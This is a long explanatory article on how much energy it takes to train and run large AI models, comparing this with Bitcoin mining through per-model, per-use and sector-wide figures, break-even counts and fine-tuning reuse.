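# The energy cost of training and reusing large AI models compared with proof-of-work cryptocurrency mining

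## What is being compared, and where the comparison came from

Training a large AI model and mining a cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin both use electricity to carry out enormous numbers of calculations. A developer trains a model over weeks or months, and people can then use it repeatedly. But Bitcoin's miners, the operators whose computers secure its shared record of payments, have to keep their machines running for as long as the currency exists, and no one can reuse their past calculations for a new task. Writers have compared the two since at least 2019, some to defend AI's electricity use and others to warn about it.

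### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, measured in watts (W). Energy is that rate multiplied by time, measured in watt-hours (Wh). Nvidia's GH200 AI processor draws up to 1,000 watts, about as much as a portable heater, as the columnist Tim Culpan noted in the Taipei Times in 2023. Running it for an hour at full power uses 1,000 Wh, or one kilowatt-hour (kWh).

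Each larger unit is a thousand times the one before it. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) estimates that a free chatbot uses around 0.6 Wh to answer a 100-word message, and that an average American household uses around 29 kWh a day. The megawatt-hour (MWh) is convenient for training runs. Google used 24 MWh to train a translation model called GShard-600B, according to figures in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), a paper written largely at the company. A gigawatt-hour (GWh) is about what 95 average American households use in a year. The usual unit for whole companies, countries and the Bitcoin network is the terawatt-hour (TWh), a trillion watt-hours. Google used 12.2 TWh in 2019.

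Estimates for AI often come in gigawatts (GW) and estimates for Bitcoin in terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so a steady draw of 1 GW comes to 8.76 TWh over a year. For instance, de Vries-Gao (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*, converted an estimated 5.3 to 9.4 GW for AI hardware built in 2023 and 2024 into 46 to 82 TWh. This is an annualised consumption, the electricity a system would use in a year if it kept drawing its present power. Gigawatts of *capacity* measure how much a data centre could draw, and it may well draw less.

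### Training, reuse and mining

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The first and usually largest stage of training is pre-training. A program hides part of a text, has the model predict it, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to improve the next prediction. Ostrovsky puts a recent run for one of the most advanced models at around 10^26 calculations.

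Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a particular job. It typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3. That is a tiny amount of data compared with the text used in pre-training.

Inference means running the finished model to produce an answer or carry out a task, without changing its parameters. Ostrovsky puts one chatbot response at about 100 trillion calculations, roughly a trillionth of the number in the training run.

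Proof of work determines who adds the next block of entries to a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly without an administrator. Miners' computers race to find a number that makes the new block pass a mathematical test. They can only guess, and the winner adds the block and collects a reward. The work is deliberately demanding because this deters spammers and helps secure the network. *Blockchain Framework for Artificial Intelligence Computation* (2022) lists both benefits but also criticizes the waste. Bitcoin still uses proof of work. Ethereum, another large blockchain, switched in 2022 to proof of stake, in which participants put up coins as a deposit instead of using electricity to compete, as *Web3 Meets AI Marketplace* (2023) describes. Since then, "crypto" in these comparisons has mostly meant Bitcoin.

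Much of the argument depends on two accounting terms. Amortisation divides energy used once, such as in training, over all the uses that follow, without reducing the total. Marginal energy is the extra energy that one more use requires. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* divides the 24 MWh used to train GShard-600B over 2 billion people, or 0.012 Wh each, and concludes that the training emissions per person are lower than those of sending one text message. However, the 2 billion are people who could use the model, so the real share depends on how many ever did. The calculation also leaves out the marginal energy of each translation.

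### How the comparison arose

The contrast between reusable and single-use computation came from people who wanted to fix mining. *Coin.AI* (2019) put mining's electricity use at about the level of Austria's and objected that the calculations had no use beyond producing the next block. It proposed a blockchain whose miners would train AI models instead of guessing numbers. *Blockchain Framework for Artificial Intelligence Computation* made a similar proposal three years later. Both papers presented AI training as a useful way to use the electricity, and training's own consumption was not yet the concern.

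AI researchers made the reuse argument separately, in 2020, without mentioning Bitcoin. Brown and colleagues discussed energy in a short section of the GPT-3 paper. Pre-training had taken several thousand petaflop/s-days, compared with tens for a version of the earlier GPT-2. (A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations a second.) They argued that one should also consider how those resources are "amortized over the lifetime of a model", since people would use it for many purposes and fine-tune it for specific tasks. As evidence that a trained model uses little energy, they gave a single figure, on the order of 0.4 kWh for 100 pages of text, or 4 Wh a page. They showed no working for it and didn't estimate how many pages GPT-3 would generate, so a reader can't tell whether training or use would take more energy.

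The essayist Gwern put the idea more bluntly in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written the same year, saying that a developer pays an "extremely steep upfront cost" for one big model and can then "reuse it everywhere at tiny marginal cost". Gwern meant money and computation as much as electricity, and listed what the developer gets in return: thousands of copies running in parallel on the hardware that trained the original, much cheaper training in related domains, and small "student" models distilled from the large one at perhaps a hundredth of the size. On this view, GPT-3 also replaced hundreds of special-purpose models that developers would otherwise have had to build one by one. But the essay's main thesis is that models keep getting better as they get bigger, and Gwern expected developers to move on to models 100 to 1,000 times larger, each of which would bring a new and higher upfront cost.

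One short passage of *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, from April 2021, contains nearly every version of the Bitcoin comparison that people still make. Training GPT-3 emitted about as much as three round trips of a full passenger jet between San Francisco and New York, while a year of Bitcoin mining emitted as much as 200,000 to 300,000 such trips. A single bitcoin purchase used about 700 kWh. The network was expected to use 78 to 121 TWh that year for about 70 million wallet holders, while Google used a tenth as much energy to serve billions of people.

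The last of these is the weakest. Google's 12.2 TWh, a 2019 figure, is a tenth of the high end of the Bitcoin range but closer to a sixth of the low end. Most of that energy was also not used for AI. De Vries-Gao cites a later paper in which Google researchers put machine learning at 10–15% of the company's energy use from 2019 to 2021.

Later in 2021 Bommasani and colleagues turned amortisation into part of a rule for deciding whether to deploy a model at all:

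V(M) = S(M) − C(M) − E(M) − O(M)

The overall value V of a model M is its net social and environmental benefit in dollars (S), minus the social cost of the carbon emitted (C), the cost of the energy (E), and other environmental effects such as pollution from chip factories (O). The paper argues that these should be added up over the model's lifetime rather than run by run, because a foundation model's costs are concentrated at the start. In its hypothetical example, BERT, an early Google language model, makes up for its upfront energy use only after about 80 tasks, compared with training a new model for each. The paper warns that some foundation models might never catch up with a simpler alternative.

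At the quoted prices of $105 per tonne of CO2 and about 14 cents per kWh, training GShard-600B comes to roughly $450 of carbon and $3,300 of electricity. Because these sums are so small, the rule's result depends almost entirely on S and on the cost of running the model afterwards. The calculation doesn't involve Bitcoin. The alternatives are a smaller model, a simpler method or no model, which are the options for someone deciding about deployment.

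A cruder comparison reached newspaper readers in August 2023, when Culpan's column set 500 tonnes of CO2 for one AI model against 72.5 million tonnes for Bitcoin, a ratio of 1 to 145,000. The 500 tonnes started from BLOOM, a multilingual language model that took 384 Nvidia chips more than 118 days to train. Researchers had estimated 24.7 tonnes for the electricity of that run, or 50.5 tonnes with networking and idle time. Culpan then multiplied by ten to allow for inference, based on a general belief about the ratio and an Amazon estimate that 90% of the *expense* of running AI comes after training. The 500 tonnes therefore combines a careful estimate of training with a guess about lifetime use, and BLOOM never had anything like ChatGPT's audience. The Bitcoin figure was also uncertain, since emissions could have been as low as 3 million tonnes if every mine had run on hydroelectricity. Culpan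 still opened the column by warning that AI as a whole might come to rival Bitcoin, because a dozen or more large companies were racing to build such models and each would build more than one.

Within weeks, Scientific American's *The AI Boom Could Use a Shocking Amount of Electricity* reported an analysis that quantified that warning. Alex de Vries, a data scientist already known for criticising cryptocurrency's energy use, estimated that if Nvidia shipped 1.5 million AI servers a year by 2027, as the trend suggested, those servers would use at least 85.4 TWh a year at full capacity, a steady draw of about 9.75 GW.

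In 2025 the same researcher, now publishing as de Vries-Gao, made the comparison with Bitcoin explicit and projected that AI systems could reach 23 GW by the end of that year, overtaking Bitcoin mining. *Web3 Meets AI Marketplace* had put Bitcoin's electricity use in 2022 above Sweden's 132 TWh, which is an average of a little over 15 GW. De Vries-Gao's projection assumed that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that packages most advanced AI chips, would double its packaging capacity again and that power demand would double with it. Headlines such as TechSpot's *AI could soon consume more electricity than Bitcoin mining and entire countries* brought this comparison between the whole AI sector and the Bitcoin network to a wide public, and it has been the usual one since. The projection has held up reasonably well. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* lists about 30 GW of AI data-centre capacity for the last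 quarter of 2025, and since capacity is an upper limit on the power drawn, this is compatible with de Vries-Gao's figure.

### Three questions that get confused

People who compare the energy use of AI and Bitcoin may be comparing one model with the whole Bitcoin network, one use of a model with one transaction, or the AI sector with the network. Which side uses more energy depends on the comparison.

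Culpan's 500 tonnes and the jet flights both compare one model with the whole network, and on either set of figures the model is tiny. But training a model takes a fixed amount of energy, while Bitcoin uses energy continuously, so the ratio depends on how many years of mining are counted. The comparison also omits the computation that AI companies use on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models, which Ostrovsky reports is many times what they use on final training runs. A fair comparison with the whole network would include all of this computation, at every company, each year.

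Per use, the gap looks even larger: 0.6 Wh for a chatbot answer in 2026 against 700 kWh for a bitcoin purchase in 2021, a ratio of more than a million to one. But not sending a prompt saves the energy of answering it, while not making a payment saves almost nothing, because miners compete for the next block whether or not it includes that payment. The 700 kWh is the network's total energy use divided by the number of payments. "One use" of AI has also become harder to define. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, points out that agents, programs that pursue a task through many steps, can break one request into many model calls and checks, so counting prompts misses most of what happens afterwards.

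Comparing the whole AI sector with the whole mining network at least sets one total rate of energy use against another, and AI's is larger. Reuse does not help AI in this comparison, because a model shared by a billion people uses very little training energy per answer but adds all of their inference to the total. Energy per use and energy for the sector can therefore move in opposite directions, and recently they have. According to the International Energy Agency's summary *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, the power needed for each AI task is falling rapidly, yet electricity demand from data centres rose 17% in 2025, and demand from those focused on AI rose even faster.

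## How much energy it takes to train one model

Few developers publish the measured energy use of a training run, so researchers usually calculate it afterwards. The calculation is a short multiplication, but reliable inputs are hard to find. Two careful estimates of the same run can differ by a factor of nearly two just because one counts more of the equipment.

### The formula and its inputs

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* gives the formula in its usual form:

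energy (kWh) = number of chips × average power per chip (W) × hours × PUE ÷ 1,000

The power per chip should include its share of the server's memory, ordinary processors, fans and network links. Multiplying by the number of chips gives the total power draw of the machines, and multiplying that by the hours of training gives the energy they use. The last factor is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a facility's total electricity divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. It accounts for cooling and the losses in converting voltage. In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, a 2022 follow-up by much the same Google team, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues give a PUE of 1.58 for the average data centre in 2020 and about 1.10 for the large cloud providers. Using the average for a run in one of those providers' data centres therefore overstates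 its energy use by more than 40%.

"Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training" (2021) estimates that training GPT-3 used 1,287 MWh of electricity, about as much as 120 average American households use in a year. The paper assumes 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips. OpenAI had measured an average of 330 W for each chip with its share of the server, so together they drew 3.3 MW. Over 14.8 days, or about 355 hours, that comes to 1,170 MWh. Data center overhead, such as cooling, adds another 10% (a PUE of 1.10).

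The 10,000 chips came from an Nvidia press release, though, and the 14.8 days came from working backwards. OpenAI had published the total number of calculations in the run, 3.14 × 10^23, and told the Google team that each chip managed 24.6 trillion calculations a second. Those two numbers allow a second route to the same answer:

energy (joules) = total calculations ÷ calculations per joule × PUE

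A joule is one watt for one second, and 3.6 billion joules make a megawatt-hour. A V100 doing 24.6 trillion calculations a second on 330 W performs about 75 billion calculations per joule. At that rate, GPT-3's 3.14 × 10^23 calculations take 4.2 trillion joules, which is again 1,170 MWh, or 1,287 MWh with the overhead. The number of chips doesn't affect the total, so 10,000 chips running for two weeks use the same energy as 1,000 chips running for twenty weeks. The agreement between the two methods doesn't confirm the GPT-3 figure, since both use the same data.

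Outsiders most often have to guess the speed a chip actually achieves. The V100's peak is 125 trillion calculations a second, so GPT-3 ran at about 20% of it, and an estimate using the data sheet's speed would have been roughly 250 MWh. Outsiders often have to guess average power too, and a chip's rated power can be too low or too high. The V100 is rated at 300 W, slightly less than OpenAI measured with the server included. Google's TPU v3 chips are rated at 450 W but averaged only 245 to 310 W in four training runs, server included.

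*Hugging Carbon* (2026) tested how much such guesses affect emission estimates for models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, by treating known details as missing. With partial information, 90% of its estimates stayed within a factor of about 1.2, and with hardly any information, within a factor of about 2. These results are reassuring for shared models but are weaker evidence about the largest commercial ones, whose developers often keep even the size of the model secret.

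### Figures for named models

*BLOOM* (2022) reports that training BLOOM took 433 MWh. This averages almost exactly 400 W for each of the 384 chips over the 118-day run. Since 400 W is the rated maximum of the A100 chips used, the figure looks like an estimate from rated power with no allowance for cooling. Meta's *LLaMA* (2023) estimates that developing its family of models took about 2,638 MWh. It multiplies GPU-hours (one graphics chip running for one hour) by the chip's power and an assumed overhead factor (PUE) of 1.1.

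For later models, Meta has published GPU-hours, from which readers must calculate the energy themselves. Meta's 2024 model card for Llama 3.1 lists 39.3 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips for three models, the largest with 405 billion parameters. At the H100's rated power of 700 W, this is 27.5 GWh. Meta's 2025 model card, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, gives 5.0 million hours for the smaller Scout model, or 3.5 GWh. The card says its power figure is adjusted for the data centre's efficiency, but the figure is 700 W, the rated power of the chip alone, so no adjustment is visible.

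The best measurements come from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes nearly everything about its OLMo models. For *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), Morrison, Na and colleagues logged the power drawn by the graphics chips in one server several times a second throughout each training run, then scaled the result up to all the servers. An H100 chip drew over 600 W while training and a little over 100 W each time the system paused to save a copy of the model. OLMo 2 7B, with 7 billion parameters, took 157 MWh, OLMo 2 13B took 230 MWh, and the whole series took 913 MWh. These figures are lower bounds because the team logged only the graphics chips, not the rest of the server.

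Even these figures are not fully consistent. *OLMo* (2024), the paper on the first models in the series, gives 239 MWh for its 7-billion-parameter models, including 10% for data-centre overhead. Morrison and colleagues list two such runs at 149 and 114 MWh, a total of 263 MWh, which is about 10% more. Probably either *OLMo* left out the overhead or Morrison and colleagues added it twice.

At the far end is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 310 GWh, starting from 246 million H100-hours:

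- 246 million hours × 700 W = 172 GWh for the chips at full power
- × 2.03 for the rest of the computing hardware = 350 GWh
- × 1.2 for PUE = 420 GWh
- × 0.75, because chips in training typically draw about three quarters of peak power = 315 GWh, or about 310 before rounding

Together these factors raise the average power per H100 to about 1,280 W, compared with Meta's figure of 700 W. Training Llama 3.1 would have taken about 50 GWh by Epoch AI's accounting, instead of 27.5 GWh.

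The weak point of this estimate is the 246 million hours, which Epoch AI inferred from what was known about Grok 3 and from xAI's often vague public statements. The second route offers a rough check, using Epoch AI's separate estimate that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 calculations. Over 246 million hours, each chip would have averaged some 565 trillion calculations a second, or 57% of an H100's peak at the usual 16-bit precision. That is high compared with GPT-3's 20%. At 40%, the same computation would have needed about 350 million hours and 450 GWh. Lower-precision arithmetic, which is faster, could also explain the high rate. The 310 GWh estimate therefore probably has the right order of magnitude, but its second digit is unreliable.

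Ostrovsky describes Grok 4's training energy as enough for a town of 4,000 Americans for a year, but this counts all energy use per person, including fuel for cars and factories. Counting only household electricity, 310 GWh would supply around 29,000 homes for a year.

| Model | Released | Training energy | Measured or estimated | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (11 billion parameters) | 2019 | 86 MWh | Measured | *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* |
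| GPT-3 | 2020 | 1,287 MWh | Calculated from measured power and speed | *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* |
| BLOOM | 2022 | 433 MWh | Estimated, apparently from rated power | *BLOOM* |
| LLaMA, whole family | 2023 | 2,638 MWh | Estimated from GPU-hours | *LLaMA* |
| Llama 3.1, three models | 2024 | 27,500 MWh | Estimated from published GPU-hours at 700 W | Meta |
| OLMo 2 13B | 2024 | 230 MWh | Measured, graphics chips only, plus PUE | Morrison and colleagues |
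| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 3,500 MWh | Estimated from published GPU-hours at 700 W | Meta |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 310,000 MWh | Estimated, including the GPU-hours | Epoch AI |

Training Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as many calculations as training GPT-3 but only about 240 times the energy, which is six or seven times as much computation per unit of electricity. Developers save energy through model design as well as better hardware. Google's GLaM, from 2021, has seven times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses only 8% of them for any given word. It scored higher than GPT-3 and took 2.8 times less energy to train, according to Patterson and colleagues. They predicted from results like this that the carbon footprint of training would level off and then shrink within the decade if everyone adopted the best practices. Efficiency kept improving, but the largest developers used the gains for larger training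 runs. The power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year, according to Ostrovsky.

The table stops in 2025 because the leading models of 2026 appear to have neither a disclosed figure nor an estimate with checkable inputs. In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) examined 754 notable models and found that direct reporting of energy or emissions peaked in 2022, at 10% of that year's models. By early 2025, most new models came with no usable information at all. Extending the trend to 2026 would be risky because a newer model's final training run isn't always larger. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less computation for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, though it probably spent more on developing GPT-5 overall.

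### What the final run leaves out

All but one or two of the figures in the table cover only the run or runs that produced a finished model. They leave out experiments on smaller models, failed runs and unreleased models. The energy these add varies greatly between projects.

Morrison and colleagues logged 459 MWh of energy use across 813 development runs for OLMo, about half the 913 MWh used for the training itself. Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters accounted for about 70% of the development energy. The overhead was larger for BLOOM, with intermediate runs and evaluation producing about 63% of the emissions from all the project's computing and the final run producing the rest.

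The ratio of development compute to final training compute can be far higher for small models. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) examined the logs of a language-analysis model they had built the year before. Training it once took 120 GPU-hours. Developing it took 4,789 jobs over 172 days and almost 240,000 GPU-hours, about 2,000 times as much. The ratio is much lower for large models partly because repeating a month-long run on thousands of chips that many times would be too expensive.

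For the big commercial developers, the only evidence is about money. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and another $1.8 billion on inference. The $5 billion combines $3 billion that press reports called training with $2 billion for research. The second number is itself a guess, because the reports gave $1 billion as one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years", and Epoch AI assumed two. It then estimated the cost of the final runs for the models that OpenAI released over roughly the following year. GPT-4.5 alone may have occupied between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. (At the power per chip assumed for Grok 4, the two extremes come to about 110 and 510 GWh, so Grok 4 was probably no freak.)

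All of OpenAI's final training runs together cost about $500 million, or 9.6% of its research and development compute spending. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared this share with those of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their computing costs when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's. The research totals for these two companies come from their own filings, so they are more reliable than OpenAI's. The cost of their final runs is still Epoch AI's estimate, and about 40% of the MiniMax figure comes from a single video model, for which estimates range from $5 million to $51 million.

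The energy multiplier is probably smaller than the spending multiplier, so it would be wrong to multiply every final run's energy by ten. A rented chip costs the same whether it is busy or idle, but it uses much less electricity when idle, and Denain and Wu point out that chips sit idle more often during research, while jobs fail or someone hunts for a bug. The company totals also include basic research and work on future models, which the OLMo and BLOOM figures mostly don't. But the multiplier could easily be five, which would mean about 1.5 TWh in all for a run the size of Grok 4. xAI has published nothing that would confirm or rule out that figure.

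Many figures also cover only pre-training, including the GPU-hours in the Llama 4 card and the 239 MWh in the first OLMo paper. Developers now follow pre-training with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and the training process strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. Generating these attempts keeps chips less fully occupied than pre-training does, so Denain and Wu assume a lower utilisation for this stage. Lower utilisation means more chip time, and presumably more electricity, for each calculation.

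Equipment also uses electricity when it is switched on but not training. *BLOOM* attributes 30% of the run's 81 tonnes of CO2 to the electricity used in training, 55% to idle equipment and the computing cluster, and 14% to manufacturing. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) gives a smaller total of 50.5 tonnes for the same model, so the idle share is uncertain. The training electricity in the headline figure accounts for less than half of the emissions on either total.

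Morrison and colleagues estimated the emissions from making the hardware used for OLMo. Nvidia doesn't publish this figure for its chips, so they used the value from the BLOOM estimate, 3,700 kg of CO2 equivalent for a server with eight chips. Dividing by eight and then by an assumed working life of four years gives 0.013 kg per GPU-hour. Over the project's 1.65 million GPU-hours, this comes to 22 tonnes, compared with 312 tonnes for training and 159 for development. Making the hardware therefore appears to account for less than 5% of the total, but this result depends on a figure for a different generation of chip.

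### The "five cars" estimate

The best-known figure for training a model is mistaken, and it describes developing a model rather than training one. It comes from the same 2019 paper by Strubell and colleagues, who wanted to make language researchers aware of the resources their experiments used. They ran several published models on their own machines for up to a day each, recorded the power draw, took the full training times from the original papers and applied a PUE of 1.58. They estimated that training the larger version of the original Transformer, the design behind today's language models, used 201 kWh and emitted 192 pounds of CO2.

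Strubell and colleagues also estimated the energy used by a neural architecture search, in which a program tries thousands of model designs to find a better one. Google had used such a search to find a variant of the Transformer called the Evolved Transformer, and had reported 979 million training steps. Strubell and colleagues assumed that each step took as long as a step in training the full-size Transformer. On that assumption, the search would have taken 274,120 hours on eight chips, used 656 MWh and emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of CO2, about five times the lifetime emissions of a car, including fuel.

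In the paper's opening table, the search appears under the heading "Training one model (GPU)", directly below the ordinary Transformer and a few lines below the entry for a car. One author posted the table on Twitter, and MIT Technology Review and Forbes reported it. A reader who saw only the table could understandably but wrongly conclude that training an AI model emits as much as five cars.

The Google team found that the estimate had assumed 18.7 times too much computation, because the search had used a small stand-in task, with a model that needed 2.3 times less computation per step and batches of data an eighth of the size. Google had also run the search on its own more efficient chips, in a data centre with a PUE of 1.10, which accounts for another factor of about five. The search took 200 chips 6.8 days, used 7.5 MWh and emitted 3.2 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, 88 times less than the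 estimate.

Only the factor of 18.7 is strictly a mistake. Strubell and colleagues had modelled an average American data centre with ordinary graphics chips, and for that case the corrected figure is 15.2 tonnes. The Google team, which included the people who had run the search, conceded that the necessary details were scattered across their own earlier paper. They had an obvious interest in a lower number, but they also had the measurements and showed their calculations.

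Readers who mistook the search for an ordinary training run made a much bigger error. Patterson and colleagues calculated that training the medium-sized Evolved Transformer once takes 120 chip-hours, costs about $40 and emits 2.4 kg of CO2, roughly 120,000 times less than the 284 tonnes estimated for the search. A developer also runs a search once for a whole class of models. Google used the Evolved Transformer design to train a chatbot called Meena and saved about 15 times the energy the search had used.

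Luccioni and colleagues, including Strubell, examined 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use in April 2025 and found that 9% still used the five-car comparison, despite its correction. The emissions figure behind it, originally too high, was by then too low for large models. Google reports emissions of 1,248 tonnes for its Gemma family, over four times the five-car figure, and Meta reports 11,390 tonnes for Llama 3, about 40 times. The uncorrected energy estimate of 656 MWh is about half of what GPT-3 took to train and about 1/470 of the estimate for Grok 4.

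## How reuse spreads the energy of training

The 310 GWh estimated for Grok 4 would be an absurd amount of electricity for one answer, but it comes to about a third of a watt-hour for each of a trillion answers. A simple formula spreads the energy over the uses:

energy per use = (development + training + adaptation) ÷ number of uses + inference energy per use

Development here means the experiments and failed runs before the final training run. Adaptation means fine-tuning and other changes to the finished model. Each use's share of this energy shrinks towards zero as the model is used more. Inference energy per use doesn't shrink in this way, because every answer needs its own computation.

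Suppose a model takes 1,000 MWh to develop and train, and 1 Wh to run once. After a million uses, each use accounts for 1,000 Wh of training energy plus 1 Wh of inference. After a billion uses, training and inference each account for 1 Wh per use, and after a trillion, the training share falls to 0.001 Wh. By then, total energy use has grown from about 1 GWh to about 1 TWh. Sending extra prompts to spread the training energy therefore lowers the average per use but increases the total.

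The number of uses at which the two parts are equal is the break-even count:

break-even count = training energy ÷ inference energy per use

In the example, the break-even count is a billion answers, the point at which answering has used as much energy as training. At ten times that count, training accounts for about 9% of all the energy used so far. The term "break-even" comes from finance and is slightly misleading, since no energy has been recovered at that point. A low count can also be a sign of inefficiency, because of two models that took the same energy to train, the one that uses more electricity per answer breaks even after fewer answers.

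### Break-even counts for actual models

Training GPT-3 took 1,287 MWh. At OpenAI's unexplained figure of 0.4 kWh per 100 pages, generating about 320 million pages would use the same amount of energy. Ten million people generating one page a day each would reach that total in about a month.

Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell (2024), in *Power Hungry Processing*, measured inference energy by running 88 models on a server with eight Nvidia A100 chips. They gave each model 1,000 inputs from each dataset they tested it on and repeated every set ten times. Training logs were available for four of the models, which were fine-tuned versions of BLOOM from the BLOOMz family. The smallest, BLOOMz-560M, had taken 11 MWh to train and fine-tune and used 0.054 Wh per inference, so about 205 million inferences would use as much energy as its training and fine-tuning. BLOOMz-7B had taken 59 MWh and used 0.1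 Wh per inference, so it would take 593 million inferences to match that energy.

| Model and use | Energy to spread | Energy per use | Break-even count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, one page of text | 1,287 MWh | 4 Wh | 320 million |
| BLOOMz-560M, one very short output | 11 MWh | 0.054 Wh | 205 million |
| BLOOMz-7B, one very short output | 59 MWh | 0.1 Wh | 593 million |
| BLOOM, one query | 433 MWh | 4 Wh | 108 million |
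| Grok 4, one short query | 310,000 MWh | 0.3 Wh (assumed) | 1 trillion |
| Grok 4, one long agent task | 310,000 MWh | 50 Wh (assumed) | 6 billion |

In these tests, the BLOOMz models labelled reviews, answered questions about a passage and wrote very short summaries. Their average outputs ranged from one token (a word or part of a word) to about twelve. A chatbot answer of several hundred words would use far more energy, so a chatbot of the same size would need far fewer queries to use as much energy as its training did.

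Other features of the experiment raised the measured energy per query and so lowered the break-even count. The team fed in inputs one at a time, while a commercial service batches many together, and the readings included the idle power of the seven chips that weren't in use. According to *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025), some earlier estimates overstated energy per query by a factor of 4 to 20 because they ignored production techniques such as batching. If the same error applied to BLOOMz-7B, its break-even count would be between 2.4 and 12 billion.

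Luccioni and colleagues conclude that the break-even count, the number of queries that together use as much energy as training, grows with model size. This holds within the BLOOMz family. But they also cite a measurement of 4 Wh per query for the original BLOOM, which is 25 times as large as BLOOMz-7B, and that gives a count of only 108 million. The BLOOM measurement came from a live service and the others from a laboratory test, so how a model is run can affect the count more than its size does.

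The Grok 4 rows show that the time it takes for use to match the training energy depends heavily on what people do with the model. At 0.3 Wh for a short query, a service answering a billion queries a day would take almost three years to use as much energy as training did. At 50 Wh for a long agent task, a service running a hundred million tasks a day would take two months. Agents make training a smaller share of the total because each task uses more electricity.

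### How much training to count

All these counts leave out the energy used in development. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) give the fullest account of it in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*. They put the total for making Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, at 12.3 GWh. The final training runs took 1.9 GWh. Based on the emissions they report, experiments and failed runs took about 8.3 GWh, and generating artificial training data took another 2.0 GWh. Spreading the full 12.3 GWh over the models' uses, instead of only the energy of the final runs, raises the break-even count more than sixfold.

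The gap between final training and total computing is even wider for the speech model Moshi. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) attributes less than 4% of the computing to training the final models, 71% to designing and tuning them, and almost 14% to debugging and failed runs. The total is therefore at least 25 times the computing used for final training.

Counting all research and development as training, rather than only the final runs, can reverse the result for a whole company. On the 2024 spending estimates that Denain and Wu use, OpenAI's inference cost more than three times as much as its final training runs, but only about a third as much as all its research and development. In dollars, OpenAI was therefore past break-even on the narrower count but not on the broader one.

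Google and Meta have published inference's share of their machine-learning footprints, which allows a comparison with training without counting individual uses. In a Google study from 2022, cited by Luccioni and colleagues, inference took 60% of the company's machine-learning energy and training 40%, so its models used on average one and a half times as much energy in inference as in training. Meta's researchers attributed only about a third of the company's machine-learning carbon footprint to inference in 2021, and the rest to training, storage and data handling. Both figures predate ChatGPT. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a review, still relies on Google's work when it states that most organisations use more energy to serve models than to train them. That is probably truer now than it was then, but newer company-wide measurements would be better evidence.

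### Fine-tuning one model for many tasks

People can also reuse a model by adapting it to new tasks. Suppose a developer has K tasks, and could either train a separate model from scratch for each or pre-train one model and fine-tune it K times. Pre-training saves energy only if

K > pre-training energy ÷ (energy of training from scratch − fine-tuning energy)

If fine-tuning takes as much energy as training from scratch, no number of tasks is enough.

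Bommasani and colleagues used a comparison of this kind to calculate a threshold of about 80 tasks for BERT, which implies that each task saved about an eightieth of BERT's pre-training energy. They took their inputs from other papers and noted that a model trained from scratch may need its own energy-intensive search for good settings on every task, which would lower the threshold.

In *Energy and Carbon Considerations of Fine-Tuning BERT*, Wang, Na and colleagues (2023) measured the energy used to pre-train BERT and fine-tune it on eight datasets, rather than relying on borrowed figures. They used the same machines for both and corrected the software's energy readings with a physical meter. Pre-training used 368 kWh over 357 hours on four graphics chips. Fine-tuning used between 0.008 kWh, for a 59-second run on RTE, and 0.938 kWh, for a run of almost two hours on MNLI. Both datasets test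 whether one sentence follows from another, but RTE has about 6,000 examples and MNLI has 433,000. One pre-training run therefore used as much energy as about 45,000 fine-tuning runs on RTE or 400 on MNLI.

Even with good measurements of fine-tuning, K depends heavily on how much energy it would take to train a separate model from scratch for each task. If a from-scratch model for a task like MNLI took 5 kWh, pre-training would start to save energy after about 90 tasks. If it took 1 kWh, that number would rise to about 6,000. If nothing smaller than a full BERT did the job well enough, training from scratch would take about as much energy as pre-training, and the shared model would save energy from the second task on. Today's general-purpose models are closest to this last case, since nobody knows how to train a small model from scratch that writes working software. But a small model may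 be enough to sort reviews into positive and negative.

The energy used for fine-tuning adds up, however, because many people do it. Four hundred people who each fine-tuned BERT once on a dataset like MNLI would double the energy spent on the model, as would forty people who each tried ten settings. Wang and colleagues also measured inference and found that classifying one film review took about 0.00085 Wh. Pre-training BERT therefore used as much energy as about 430 million classifications, a count in the same range as those for BLOOMz.

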